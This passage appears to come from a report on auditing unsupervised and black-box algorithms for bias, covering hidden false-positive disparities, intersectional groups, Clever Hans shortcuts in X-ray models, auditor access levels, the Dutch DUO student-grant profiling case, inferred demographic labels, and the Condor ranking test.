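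The choice can affect what doctors learn. Suppose a subtype of a disease occurs mainly in women. An accurate clustering would put most patients with that subtype in one cluster, and so would score badly for balance. Balancing the clusters would spread these patients across them and could hide the subtype. Dickerson and colleagues make a similar criticism of two papers that tested balanced clustering on diabetes patients' records, since doctors may need to know about real differences between groups.

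But Long (2026) warns in *Capturing clinical heterogeneity* that clusters in insurance claims and health records can reflect where the data came from instead of differences between patients, and that they can encode existing inequalities. If one hospital serves mostly Black patients and records symptoms in its own way, a program may group those patients together because of how their symptoms were recorded, and the cluster may look like a disease subtype that is more common in Black patients. Long proposes a reporting standard, CREST, to make such studies more transparent.

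Group labels would reveal the skew whether a cluster reflects a disease or a hospital's paperwork, but they would not show which. To find out, researchers could check whether the cluster reappears at other hospitals, or whether its members later respond differently to treatment. They would need to do this before deciding whether to balance the clusters, because balancing could remove an artifact or erase a real subtype.

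## Why are these systems hard to audit for bias?

A hospital that suspects its patient clusters reflect paperwork can check its own records, but an outside auditor usually has much less to work with. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes the book *Auditing AI* (2026), which defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system. To check for bias, an auditor needs to know what the system did to people, whether it was right, and which groups those people belong to. Knowing how the system works also helps. With an unsupervised black-box system, most of this information may be missing, and each gap makes the others harder to work around.

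### Outcomes only for the people flagged

Suppose a tax office runs an anomaly detector on 1,000 people from each of two groups. It flags 100 people in group A and 300 in group B, and investigators confirm fraud by 10 of those flagged in A and 30 in B. The hit rate, or precision, is 10% in both groups, which the office might cite as proof that the detector is fair.

But nobody has investigated the other 900 people in group A or the other 700 in group B. The table shows three possibilities that fit the office's records.

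| Undetected frauds | Fraud caught in A | Fraud caught in B | False positive rate in A | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in either group | 100% | 100% | 9.1% | 27.8% |
| 30 in A, 10 in B | 25% | 75% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| None in A, 70 in B | 100% | 30% | 9.1% | 30.0% |

The detector may satisfy equal opportunity perfectly or violate it badly in either direction, and the matching hit rates give no clue which.

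The false positive rates are also unknown, but they vary much less because most people are honest in all three cases. If fraud is no more common among unflagged people than among flagged ones, the false positive rate must be between 9.1% and 10% in group A and between 27.8% and 30% in group B, so an honest person in group B was about three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. Equal hit rates can therefore hide a large disparity, though proving it requires an assumption about fraud among unflagged people, whom nobody has checked.

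The office could investigate a random sample of unflagged people, but fraud is rare, so the sample would have to be large. If the office checked 100 unflagged people in group A and found no fraud, the true rate among the group's unflagged people could still plausibly be as high as 3%. That would mean about 27 undetected frauds in group A, compared with the 10 the office had caught.

### Missing group labels and too many groups

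Without group labels, the auditor of this tax office would see only that the detector flagged 400 of 2,000 people and that 40 had committed fraud. These totals would hide the threefold difference in flag rates between groups. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) note in *Access Denied* that fairness research often assumes auditors have group labels, which is less realistic outside public test datasets. Privacy rules encourage organizations to share as little personal data as possible, which can hide inequalities. Auditors can estimate missing labels, but the estimates introduce errors.

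Even with the labels, an audit can miss bias because people belong to many groups at once. Suppose an employer has 50 applicants in each of four categories: single women, married women, single men and married men. It makes offers to 20 single women and 20 married men. An audit of sex alone finds that 20% of women and 20% of men got offers. An audit of marital status alone also finds 20% in each group. Yet no married women or single men got offers.

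With *m* yes-or-no attributes, there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> such combinations. Ten attributes give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. Davidson and Ravi (2022), in *Towards Auditing Unsupervised Learning Algorithms and Human Processes For Fairness*, studied how hard it is to search them for unfairness. In their formulation, a set of attributes *x* covers everyone who has at least one of them, so "female or low-income" covers all women and all poorer men. The auditor picks one cluster *T* and asks whether there is any *x* for which

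$$P(x\mid T)\le\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad P(x\mid O_k)\ge\beta\ \text{ for every other cluster } O_k$$

where *α* is smaller than *β*. With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.4, the search looks for people who are at least twice as common in every other cluster as in *T*. The word "or" doesn't prevent the search from finding narrower groups. If "male or young" is over-represented in a cluster, then the people it leaves out, older women, are under-represented.

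Davidson and Ravi proved that this problem is NP-complete even with two clusters. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Davidson and Ravi argue that repairing an unfair clustering is hard for the same reason, since moving people to help one combination may harm another.

The proof concerns the worst case, however, and a modern computer can check 1,024 combinations in moments. Auditors are likely to run short of data before they run short of computing power. If the data cover 1,000 people and ten yes-or-no attributes, the average combination has about one member. Testing all 1,024 combinations at the usual 5% significance level would also produce about 51 false alarms in a perfectly fair system.

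In a smaller experiment, Davidson and Ravi divided people in a US census dataset into six clusters, using a fairlet method that balances one attribute at a time. The four attributes were gender, education, marital status and occupation. Whichever attribute the method balanced, they found three to five combinations of the other attributes that were under-represented in at least one cluster. An auditor who checked only the attribute that the developer had balanced would have missed all of them.

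Another version of their test gives each cluster a value, because people in one cluster may get a better offer than people in another. The researchers applied it to California's 53 congressional districts, using local property taxes per person as each district's value, and most of the unfair combinations they found involved race. None of their tests covers false positive rates. They say these rates don't apply to unsupervised learning, which is true for customer segments, but the rates do apply to fraud detection.

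### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even an auditor with outcome labels can be misled when a system passes a test for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for it in unsupervised models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), a version of which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

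Researchers simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients were available. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a public GitHub collection, of which 342 showed the disease. They turned the X-rays into embeddings with PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with captions, and then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings to detect COVID-19.

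The classifier was 88.6% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients. The 70 X-rays of uninfected patients came from two sources, 45 from NIH and 25 from GitHub. The classifier made no mistakes on the NIH images but wrongly flagged 10 of the GitHub images as infected, a false positive rate of 40%. Across all 70 images the rate was only 14%, which hides the difference between the sources. With just 25 GitHub images, the true rate for that source could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%, but even 21% is far worse than the NIH result. An average could hide errors concentrated among patients of one ethnicity in the same way.

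To find the cause, the researchers used a method called BiLRP, which explains why a model treats two images as similar. The model's similarity score for images *x* and *x*′ is

$$y=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

where *Φ*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) is the *k*th number in the embedding of *x*. An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backward through the network from each of these numbers and divides it among the parts of the image that contributed to it. Let *R*<sub>*ik*</sub>(*x*) be the amount that comes from part *i*. BiLRP then computes how much part *i* of one image and part *j* of the other jointly add to the similarity:

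$$\sum_k R_{ik}(x)\,R_{jk}(x')$$

Suppose one number in the embedding is 4 for the first X-ray, with 3 coming from printed text and 1 from the lungs. For the second X-ray, it is 5, with 4 from text and 1 from the lungs. This number adds 4 × 5 = 20 to the similarity score. Of that, 3 × 4 = 12 comes from text in both images and 1 × 1 = 1 comes from the lungs in both. The remaining 7 comes from text in one image paired with lungs in the other.

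When Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, they found that the similarity between their embeddings came from text printed on both images. A classifier built on such embeddings would be poor at telling infected from uninfected patients in the GitHub collection, which fits the high false positive rate. BiLRP needed neither outcome labels nor a record of where each image came from, which makes it attractive for auditing unsupervised systems. But a person still has to decide that the text is irrelevant, and the method requires access to the model's internal calculations.

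PubMedCLIP and CheXzero are both based on CLIP, which also relied on text when it compared photographs of trucks. When the researchers added a logo to every picture, the accuracy of a classifier that used CLIP to identify types of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text raised accuracy on the pictures with logos back to 85.0%. The researchers did not try this correction on the COVID-19 classifier, so it is unclear how many of its false alarms it would have prevented.

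The researchers found a similar weakness in an anomaly detector for factory products, which compares each photograph with its closest matches among photographs of undamaged products. It missed 4% of defects at first, but 26% after they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, because it had relied partly on fine, irrelevant detail that the new method smoothed away. Blurring the photographs beforehand fixed most of the problem. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80 after the switch and rose to 0.93 with blurring.

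These flaws matter more in a pretrained model than in a single classifier because many other systems may inherit them. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the researchers' institute in Berlin, calls such models "a single point of failure". An auditor who examines only the finished system may not know which pretrained model is inside it.

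### What queries can and cannot reveal

How much an auditor can find out depends on their level of access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The table gives examples for a system that ranks CVs.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Change the name on a CV and compare its rank |
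| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as embeddings | Compare the embeddings of men's and women's CVs |
| White-box | The whole model, with the ability to train it further | Trace a similarity score to particular words |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Find out whose CVs the developer used for training |

An auditor who can only query a system can prove that it treats two otherwise identical applicants differently, but not that it never does, because there are far too many possible CVs to try. Queries also don't reveal which component causes a gap. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while still reasoning in a biased way.

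White-box access can provide some evidence that a model lacks a particular bias. If an auditor trained many classifiers on a model's embeddings and none could recover a person's sex, the model would be unlikely to treat men and women differently, though a better classifier might still succeed. Even a successful classifier would be ambiguous evidence of bias. CheXzero's embeddings, for example, contained information about race, but the model may not have used it.

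Some unsupervised systems are hard to query. A record's local outlier factor, for example, can change when its neighbors change. Some clustering methods group a fixed set of people and have no rule for placing a new person. An auditor would have to add invented people to the data and run the whole program again, which could also change the results for everyone else.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because queries produce concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, work on any kind of model, and let the auditor investigate possible problems in advance. This is compatible with the argument for deeper access, because queries show what a system does but not why, while code and documents may describe a system that differs from the one in use.

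Developers worry that deeper access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through a restricted connection or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. They compare the office visits to the on-site nuclear inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out with more than 300 inspectors.

### Incomplete data

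Zaccour and colleagues measured how restrictions on data affect an audit that should be easy. They built models to predict which of about 25,800 people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, and which of about 221,700 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They then simulated auditors trying to measure racial gaps in the predictions. These auditors knew everyone's race and true outcome, which auditors of unsupervised systems rarely do.

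Small samples could lead auditors to misidentify which group a system disadvantaged. When the parole model disadvantaged Black people by a true gap of seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap against White people instead. With samples of 500 people, a quarter did. Auditors were unlikely to get the direction of a large gap wrong, but they could still greatly over- or underestimate its size.

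Synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble the real ones, were worse. Some organizations promote them as a way to share information without exposing anyone's identity. Zaccour and colleagues tested four programs that generate them. One produced data that suggested equal treatment however large the true gap was, and the other three made real gaps look smaller. An auditor who received only synthetic records could conclude that a badly biased system was fair.

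Simple counts for each group worked much better, even after the researchers had added random noise to protect privacy. With counts from more than 5,000 people, auditors could usually interpret the gap correctly even under strong privacy protection. In practice, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only counts of past decisions and outcomes when it investigated a system for detecting childcare benefits fraud in 2021. Its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Such counts are less informative for an unsupervised detector because they omit the outcomes of unflagged people, but an auditor could at least compare flag rates between groups.

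Many organizations share little information about their systems. The Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists other difficulties, including promised data that arrived late or never, shared data that contained errors, and an algorithm that changed without notice during a 2020 study of Facebook.

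Audits are especially rare in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than 20 published audits of systems in use across Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific over a decade, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms. The count covers audits by outsiders or contractors. Magaard attributes the shortage mainly to a lack of funding rather than skill, since nobody is required to fund such audits.

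### Gaming an audit

An organization that expects an audit can prepare for it. If a company finds out which 200 of its 10,000 customers an auditor plans to check, it could adjust its decisions about them so that demographic groups appear to be treated equally, and leave at least 98% of its decisions unchanged. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) finds that a company with a sufficiently flexible model can always game an audit without losing much accuracy, and recommends that regulators get more than black-box access.

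More access would not stop every kind of manipulation. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) argues that a developer can train many models, submit the one that looks best, and escape detection under most levels of disclosure. This is easy to do with clustering. A bank could run k-means from 1,000 random starts and keep the clustering with the smallest gap between men and women. Every run would use the same unmanipulated code, and the chosen clusters might still be unfair by some measure the bank had not checked.

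*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) surveys several defenses that researchers have proposed. Auditors can compare a company's answers with what they already know or with data from an independent source. They can hide the cases they care about among many others, so that the company can't adjust its answers for only those cases. They can also ask for a cryptographic proof that the company did a calculation correctly, which it can provide without revealing the model. None of these defenses works if the auditor is helping the company cheat.

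### What outsiders can still do

*Auditing AI*, by eleven specialists writing as the Marquand House Collective, is optimistic about what outsiders can achieve. In an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), one of the eleven, computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, describes an audit as a way to learn how a system works without seeing inside it. The auditor probes the system methodically, measures the outputs and draws conclusions about its effects. Metaxa traces the method to the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether American employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws.

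One of the book's main examples is SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines developed. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were often missing from its search results and collected data to prove it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. The president of American Airlines told the board that the company had built the system to favor its own flights, and the board eventually banned such bias. The rivals had no access to the code, but they could recognize a wrong result because they knew which flights existed.

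Metaxa's group created a similar standard for a recent audit of chatbots. The researchers compiled the abortion laws of all 50 US states, asked chatbots thousands of questions about them, and compared the answers with the law. Accuracy averaged about 78%, but ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota and was generally lower in states with more restrictions.

Outsiders often have no correct answers against which to check an unsupervised system's output. They can still test whether it treats similar people differently, as Wilson and Caliskan did by changing the names on CVs, but they need a way to submit test cases. A researcher can send invented CVs to an embedding model, but can't file invented tax returns to see which ones the IRS flags. For systems like the IRS's, outsiders depend on what the agency releases or on people who volunteer their own records.

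The book's supporters and critics disagree about how much outside audits accomplish. HASTAC's enthusiastic review, *Auditing AI* (2026), highlights the audits of a proposed scoring system for kidney transplants, which measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race and prompted a debate about who should have priority. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, is more skeptical and notes that audits are slow and the penalties that follow are often small. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race. The resulting case against its parent company, Meta, was not settled until 2022, for about $115,000. Meta also had to remove the feature responsible and submit to regular independent audits, and these requirements may have mattered more than the money.

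## Can an audit find bias when labels are missing?

An auditor who has a system's decisions but no record of anyone's ethnicity can search for bias by clustering people on their other features and checking whether the system treats any cluster much worse than the rest. Researchers have tried this on student grants in the Netherlands, where official statistics let them check the result.

### The Dutch student-grant rule

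Dutch students could receive a grant for living away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the government agency that pays student grants, scored more than 350,000 students on the risk that they were really living at home. A simple rule calculated the score from type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The rule involved no machine learning, but Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) later audited it with an unsupervised tool in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*.

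The rule was

$$\text{score}=E\times(D+C)$$

where *E* runs from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education. *D* depends on age and distance, and *C* is an adjustment based on the student's age records and how long they had lived away. Leaving *C* aside, an 18-year-old at the lowest vocational level who lived 800 metres from their parents scored 1.2 × 100 = 120. A 20-year-old university student who lived 30 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 25 = 20. DUO treated 60 or more as high risk.

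DUO staff then went through the scored list and chose whom to investigate, and contractors visited those students' homes. Students who failed the check had to repay the money, and DUO could also fine them.

In 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell mostly on students from migrant families. Lawyers defending students against DUO said that 367 of their 376 clients had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that DUO hired to investigate. Students who hire lawyers may differ from the rest, so this figure was not enough to confirm the report. The first investigators also had no data on students' origins.

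### How the clustering tool works

Holstege and colleagues adapted a method that Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya published in 2021 for recommendation systems. It has six steps.

1. Choose a bias metric, which is a number for each person that the search will compare across clusters. The researchers used 1 for students rated high risk and 0 for everyone else. They did not use whether students were entitled to their grants, because they had that information for only 3,179 people.
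2. Set aside 20% of the students for testing, and put the rest in a single cluster.
3. Find the cluster in which the metric varies most and split it in two. The researchers did this with k-modes, a version of k-means for categories, which represents each cluster by its most common values instead of its averages.
4. Repeat until any further split would make a cluster too small.
5. Assign each held-out student to the cluster with the most similar centre, and test whether the metric differs between that cluster and everyone else.
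6. Make the test stricter to allow for the number of clusters. With three clusters and a 5% threshold, each difference must pass at 5%/3, or about 1.7%.

The metric's standard deviation is 0.5 when half of a cluster is high risk but only 0.17 when 3% is, so the search concentrates on clusters where the rule treats people in the same cluster differently.

Testing on held-out students matters because the tool looks for clusters that differ. In simulations with no real bias, the clusters still differed substantially on the data used to create them, but the differences disappeared on new data. The 2021 method had no such test.

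### What the tool found

The audit covered 298,882 students who received the grant in 2014 or 2019. The researchers left out students for whom the rule had produced no score, often because the distance was unknown, and clustered the remaining 253,575. The table shows the clusters for 2014.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical education | University | Higher professional | Vocational |
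| Typical distance from parents | Far | Slightly far | Near |
| Rated high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European migration background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |

Among the held-out students, the rule rated 49% of cluster 3 as high risk, compared with 14% of everyone else. The 2019 data produced two clusters, with 46% and 17% rated high risk.

The last row of the table comes from Statistics Netherlands. For each combination of education, age and distance, it counted the students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. Students with the same combination always belong to the same cluster, so the researchers could add up the counts to estimate each cluster's makeup without seeing any student's background.

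Cluster 3 is associated with migration background, but only weakly. By these estimates, 41% of the students in cluster 3 had a non-European background, and about two-thirds of all students with that background were in the other clusters.

The test was also easy because the researchers gave the tool the same three features that the rule used, so the tool was almost certain to find clusters that the rule scored differently. Anyone with the rule's table of points could have seen that it counted against vocational students who lived near their parents. Only the official statistics showed that many of those students came from migrant families.

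A statistically significant difference in flag rates is weak evidence of unfairness. Holstege and colleagues simulated data in which the true outcome was equally common in every cluster. An ordinary test still often found significant differences in the model's predictions, because the predictions depended on the same features as the clusters. They suggest a permutation test, but it requires outcome labels because it shuffles the outcomes many times to estimate how large the differences would be if the features were unrelated to the outcomes.

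### What the government did

The Dutch government acted before this audit appeared, so the tool confirmed a known problem. The education minister stopped the profiling in June 2023, and DUO switched to checking students at random. In March 2024, after an investigation by the consultancy PwC, the government apologized for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule had disadvantaged some groups without justification.

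Statistics Netherlands then linked its records on origin to DUO's. The Tweede Kamer's *Studiefinanciering* (May 2024), a letter from the minister to the lower house of parliament, says that the linked data confirmed the earlier conclusion and suggested an even stronger bias than PwC had found. According to a later letter with the same title (November 2024), the rule rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and DUO staff picked them for home visits six times as often. Much of the disparity therefore arose after the automated score, so an audit of the score alone would have missed that part. The investigators found no sign that individual officials had caused the disparity deliberately, but work instructions may have contributed, such as one that excluded student housing from the visits.

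DUO also had some outcome labels from random checks in 2014 and 2017. In these checks, age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The labels therefore showed that the rule had no sound basis for treating vocational students as higher risk, which the clusters could not show. The Dutch data protection authority also found no objective justification for the criteria, according to the trade magazine Computable.

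In November 2024 the minister announced that DUO would reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the profiling since 2012. The reversals affected about 10,000 students and were expected to cost €47 million, plus about €14 million for administration. A court had just ruled in one student's case that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit because the selection was discriminatory. The minister acknowledged that some students who had deliberately cheated would also get their money back.

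### Discovered groups that don't match demographics

Medical researchers use a similar approach, called subgroup discovery, to find the patients for whom a model works badly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues applied it to a supervised model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays (*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, 2026). They computed embeddings of the X-rays with CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and clustered the X-rays using these embeddings and the diagnostic model's predictions. The search used neither the true diagnoses nor the patients' demographics.

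It produced 15 groups, in which the model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. When the researchers instead grouped the X-rays by recorded features, such as sex, age, race, other illnesses and image angle, accuracy ranged only from 80% to 94%. The share of enlarged hearts the model detected ranged from 10% to 98% across the discovered groups, compared with 39% to 60% across the recorded ones.

The method itself causes part of the wider range, because it clusters partly on the model's predictions and so tends to group together patients the model predicts are ill. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly everyone, which was correct for the 61% or so who had one but wrong for almost everyone else. A hospital could send that group's X-rays to a specialist, but the grouping does not show what the patients have in common.

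The discovered groups mostly reflected how the images were taken, for example from the front or the side, and whether they showed medical devices such as tubes. A few also partly reflected demographics. In a group that was disproportionately male with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. But the only ethnicity strongly associated with any group was Pacific Islander.

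Comparing patients by race shows that the model wrongly diagnosed an enlarged heart in about 11% of Black patients without one, compared with 6% of White patients. None of the 15 discovered groups was strongly associated with being Black, so an auditor who relied on those groups to look for racial discrimination could have missed this gap.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, found the same pattern in photographs of skin lesions. The model correctly classified only 5% of the 738 lesions in one discovered group. The groups corresponded well to visual features such as lesion color and size, but poorly to the patient's sex.

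Clustering can miss even a large disparity. Suppose a system flags 40% of a minority and 10% of everyone else. The auditor's search produces two clusters of 1,000 people, each with 100 members of the minority. The system then flags 130 people in each cluster, 40 from the minority and 90 others, so comparing the clusters' flag rates doesn't reveal the disparity.

Clustering worked better on the Dutch grants than on the X-rays because it had only three features, all related to migration background. X-rays vary in many ways that affect a model's accuracy more than the patient's race does. A search for the largest gap will find whatever causes it, which may not be a characteristic that discrimination law protects.

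### Inferring the missing group labels

If privacy law or company policy prevents an auditor from collecting group labels, the auditor can try to infer them. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) inferred the gender and race of people who appeared in LinkedIn's search results for job candidates. A common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

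Inferring people's race can produce large errors. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, tested the method on 100,000 North Carolina voters, whose records include race. They assigned a race whenever its probability exceeded 50%. Of the people labeled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labeled White, 14% were Black.

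Such errors make a system look fairer than it is, because each inferred group contains many people from the other. Suppose a system flags 20% of Black people and 10% of everyone else, and that mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the flags. With the error rates above, the auditor would measure

$$0.50\times20\%+0.50\times10\%=15\%$$

for people labeled Black and

$$0.14\times20\%+0.86\times10\%=11.4\%$$

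for people labeled White. A gap of 10 percentage points would look like one of less than four.

An auditor who knows the labels' error rates can calculate the true gap. Imana and colleagues designed such a correction for online advertising, where an auditor runs two job ads for the same audience at the same time and compares who sees each one. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor cannot correct individual labels. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, audits with the correction detected bias that audits using uncorrected labels missed.

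The correction requires error rates from people similar to those in the audit, and it ignores uncertainty in those rates. It also assumes that the platform's bias depends on people's true race. If the platform reacts to the same surnames and neighborhoods that the auditor used to infer race, it may treat Black people with typically "White" names differently from other Black people, and the correction could be wrong. Accepting only more confident labels reduces errors but excludes many people. When Imana and colleagues raised the confidence threshold from 50% to 70%, the share of White people among those labeled Black fell only from 47% to 38%.

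### Protecting a group that nobody has identified

Another approach is to train a model to do well for the worst-off group, whichever group that is. Holstege and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) limit the average error of any group above a chosen size. Lahoti and colleagues (2020) train a second model to find the kinds of cases where the main model does badly, and give those cases more weight.

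It can be possible to limit every group's average error without group labels if no group is too small. As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 people and every group worth protecting has at least 100 members. No such group can have a higher average error than the 100 people with the largest errors, so reducing the average error of those 100 people lowers the limit for every group.

But those 100 people may have little in common except unusual or badly recorded data, in which case training will focus on them instead of on a disadvantaged group. A lower ceiling also doesn't guarantee equal treatment below it, and Holstege and colleagues note that these methods' results do not always pass the usual tests of equality between groups.

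Both methods are also hard to transfer to unsupervised systems because they measure errors against outcome labels. An autoencoder could use its reconstruction error in place of label-based error, but training it to reduce the largest errors could make it reconstruct fraudulent claims well and so fail to flag them.

Discovered groups offer a compromise because they give training a specific target. Bissoto and colleagues noticed that one of the groups on which their model performed worst contained many patients with pacemakers. They retrained the model to do better on that group, and its accuracy on pacemaker patients (averaged over those with and without enlarged hearts) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. That test included only 200 X-rays, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

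### Estimating errors without outcome labels

Sometimes the auditor knows everyone's group but not the right answers. Gaggion, Echeveste and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised bias discovery in medical image segmentation*, studied models that outline the heart and lungs in chest X-rays. Their method estimates the quality of an outline using similar X-rays that experts have already outlined. It stretches the new X-ray to line up with each of these, applies the same stretch to the model's outline, and measures how much it overlaps with the expert's. After stretching, a good outline should fit other people's organs better than a bad one. The auditor then compares the average overlap for men and women.

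The researchers tested the method on 144 simulated cases with a known gap, which they created by using a better-trained model for one sex than for the other. The method identified which sex had worse outlines in 90% of cases for the lungs and 92% for the heart. When they excluded the smallest gaps, the figures rose to 100% and 96%. The estimated size of the gap was less reliable because it was off by a factor that differed between organs.

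This works because everyone's lungs have roughly the same shape, so an expert's outline of one patient's lungs is informative about another's. Auditors have no comparable way to match one insurance claim to another to find out whether it is fraudulent. The method also needs reference X-rays that represent both groups well. If most of them came from men, a correct outline of a woman's lungs might fit them badly and look like an error.

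### Auditing a ranking that nobody can query

An auditor may have a finished ranking, such as a list of job applicants, but be unable to submit test cases. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Condor for this situation. The auditor needs the ranking *R*, each person's protected attributes *Z*, and the features *X* that the ranking may legitimately use. Condor tests whether *Z* and *R* are independent once *X* is taken into account.

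The audit first computes how similar each pair of people is in *X*, in *Z* and in *R*. It removes the part of the similarity in *Z* and *R* that *X* can predict, then measures how strongly the remainders are associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether the score could be due to chance, it generates 1,000 sets of artificial protected attributes that depend only on *X* and computes a score for each. If only 12 of the artificial scores are at least as high as the real one, a score that high would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time.

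Ferrara and colleagues combine this with a simpler test of whether *Z* and *R* are related at all.

| | No relation left after accounting for *X* | Relation left after accounting for *X* |
|---|---|---|
| ***Z* and *R* unrelated overall** | No influence | Impossible, according to the researchers |
| ***Z* and *R* related overall** | Indirect influence, through *X* | Direct influence |

For example, gender influences the ranking indirectly if women rank lower only because they have less recorded experience, and directly if they rank lower than men with the same experience.

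The "impossible" result can occur when different influences cancel out, which the proof assumes never happens. Suppose women have more experience than men, but an employer marks them down for being women by just enough to offset that advantage. Sex and rank would then be unrelated overall, even though the employer was discriminating directly. An auditor who got this result should investigate it.

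Whether discrimination appears direct or indirect also depends on what the auditor includes in *X*. If the ranking uses postcode and the auditor leaves postcode out, discrimination by postcode can look like direct use of ethnicity. The same discrimination looks indirect, and may seem legitimate, if the auditor includes it. A tool such as SOMtime could help show whether *X* contains traces of a protected attribute, but not whether the ranking uses them.

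Condor did well at avoiding false alarms. When the researchers replaced the protected attribute with random noise, Condor correctly found no influence, while two of three established methods reported some. But it could miss real influence. In one experiment, the researchers ranked criminal defendants by a weighted mix of a score based on legitimate features and a score based on protected attributes. Condor reported no influence until the protected score had about half the weight. That score may have affected the ranking less than its weight suggests, since the score may vary little from person to person, but a ranking that passes the test may still discriminate directly.

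The researchers also ran Condor on five public datasets and found a direct influence of race in one, a set of US census records. People's actual income served as the ranking there, so the result concerns income inequality, not bias in an algorithm.

### What a positive or null finding supports

The methods test for different properties, so "bias" can mean different things in two audit reports. Training for the worst-off group is not in the table because it changes a model without testing it.

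| Method | What a positive finding supports | What a null finding supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware clustering | The system treats people with certain features differently. Group data must show who they are. | The clusters found have similar flag rates. A minority spread across them may still fare worse. |
| Subgroup discovery | The model does badly on a certain kind of case. | The search found no such kind of case. Gaps by race or sex remain possible. |
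| Inferred group labels | A gap probably exists and is probably larger than measured, if labeling errors are unrelated to treatment. | Very little, unless the sample is large and the auditor corrects for errors. |
| Estimated errors | The model probably does worse for the group indicated. The size of the gap is uncertain. | A large gap is unlikely, if the reference cases suit both groups. |
| Condor | The listed features do not fully explain the relation between the attribute and the ranking. | The test detected no direct influence. Indirect influence needs the other test. |

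None of the positive findings establishes discrimination by itself. Showing discrimination in the Dutch case required evidence about students' origins and evidence that the rule's criteria were unjustified, neither of which the clustering provided.

A null finding is more informative if the auditor shows that the method would have detected a real disparity. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests for hiring, lending and medical triage decisions in which applicants differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons found a significant difference. They then planted disparities of known sizes in the data, and the audit's measurements tracked those sizes, so the audit is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

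An auditor could test a clustering tool the same way, by altering some records so that the system appears to flag an invented minority more often, then checking whether the tool finds that minority. The auditor should try minorities spread across many clusters as well as minorities contained in one, since the tool will find the second kind much more easily.

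## What do ethics frameworks and AI regulations ask of these systems?

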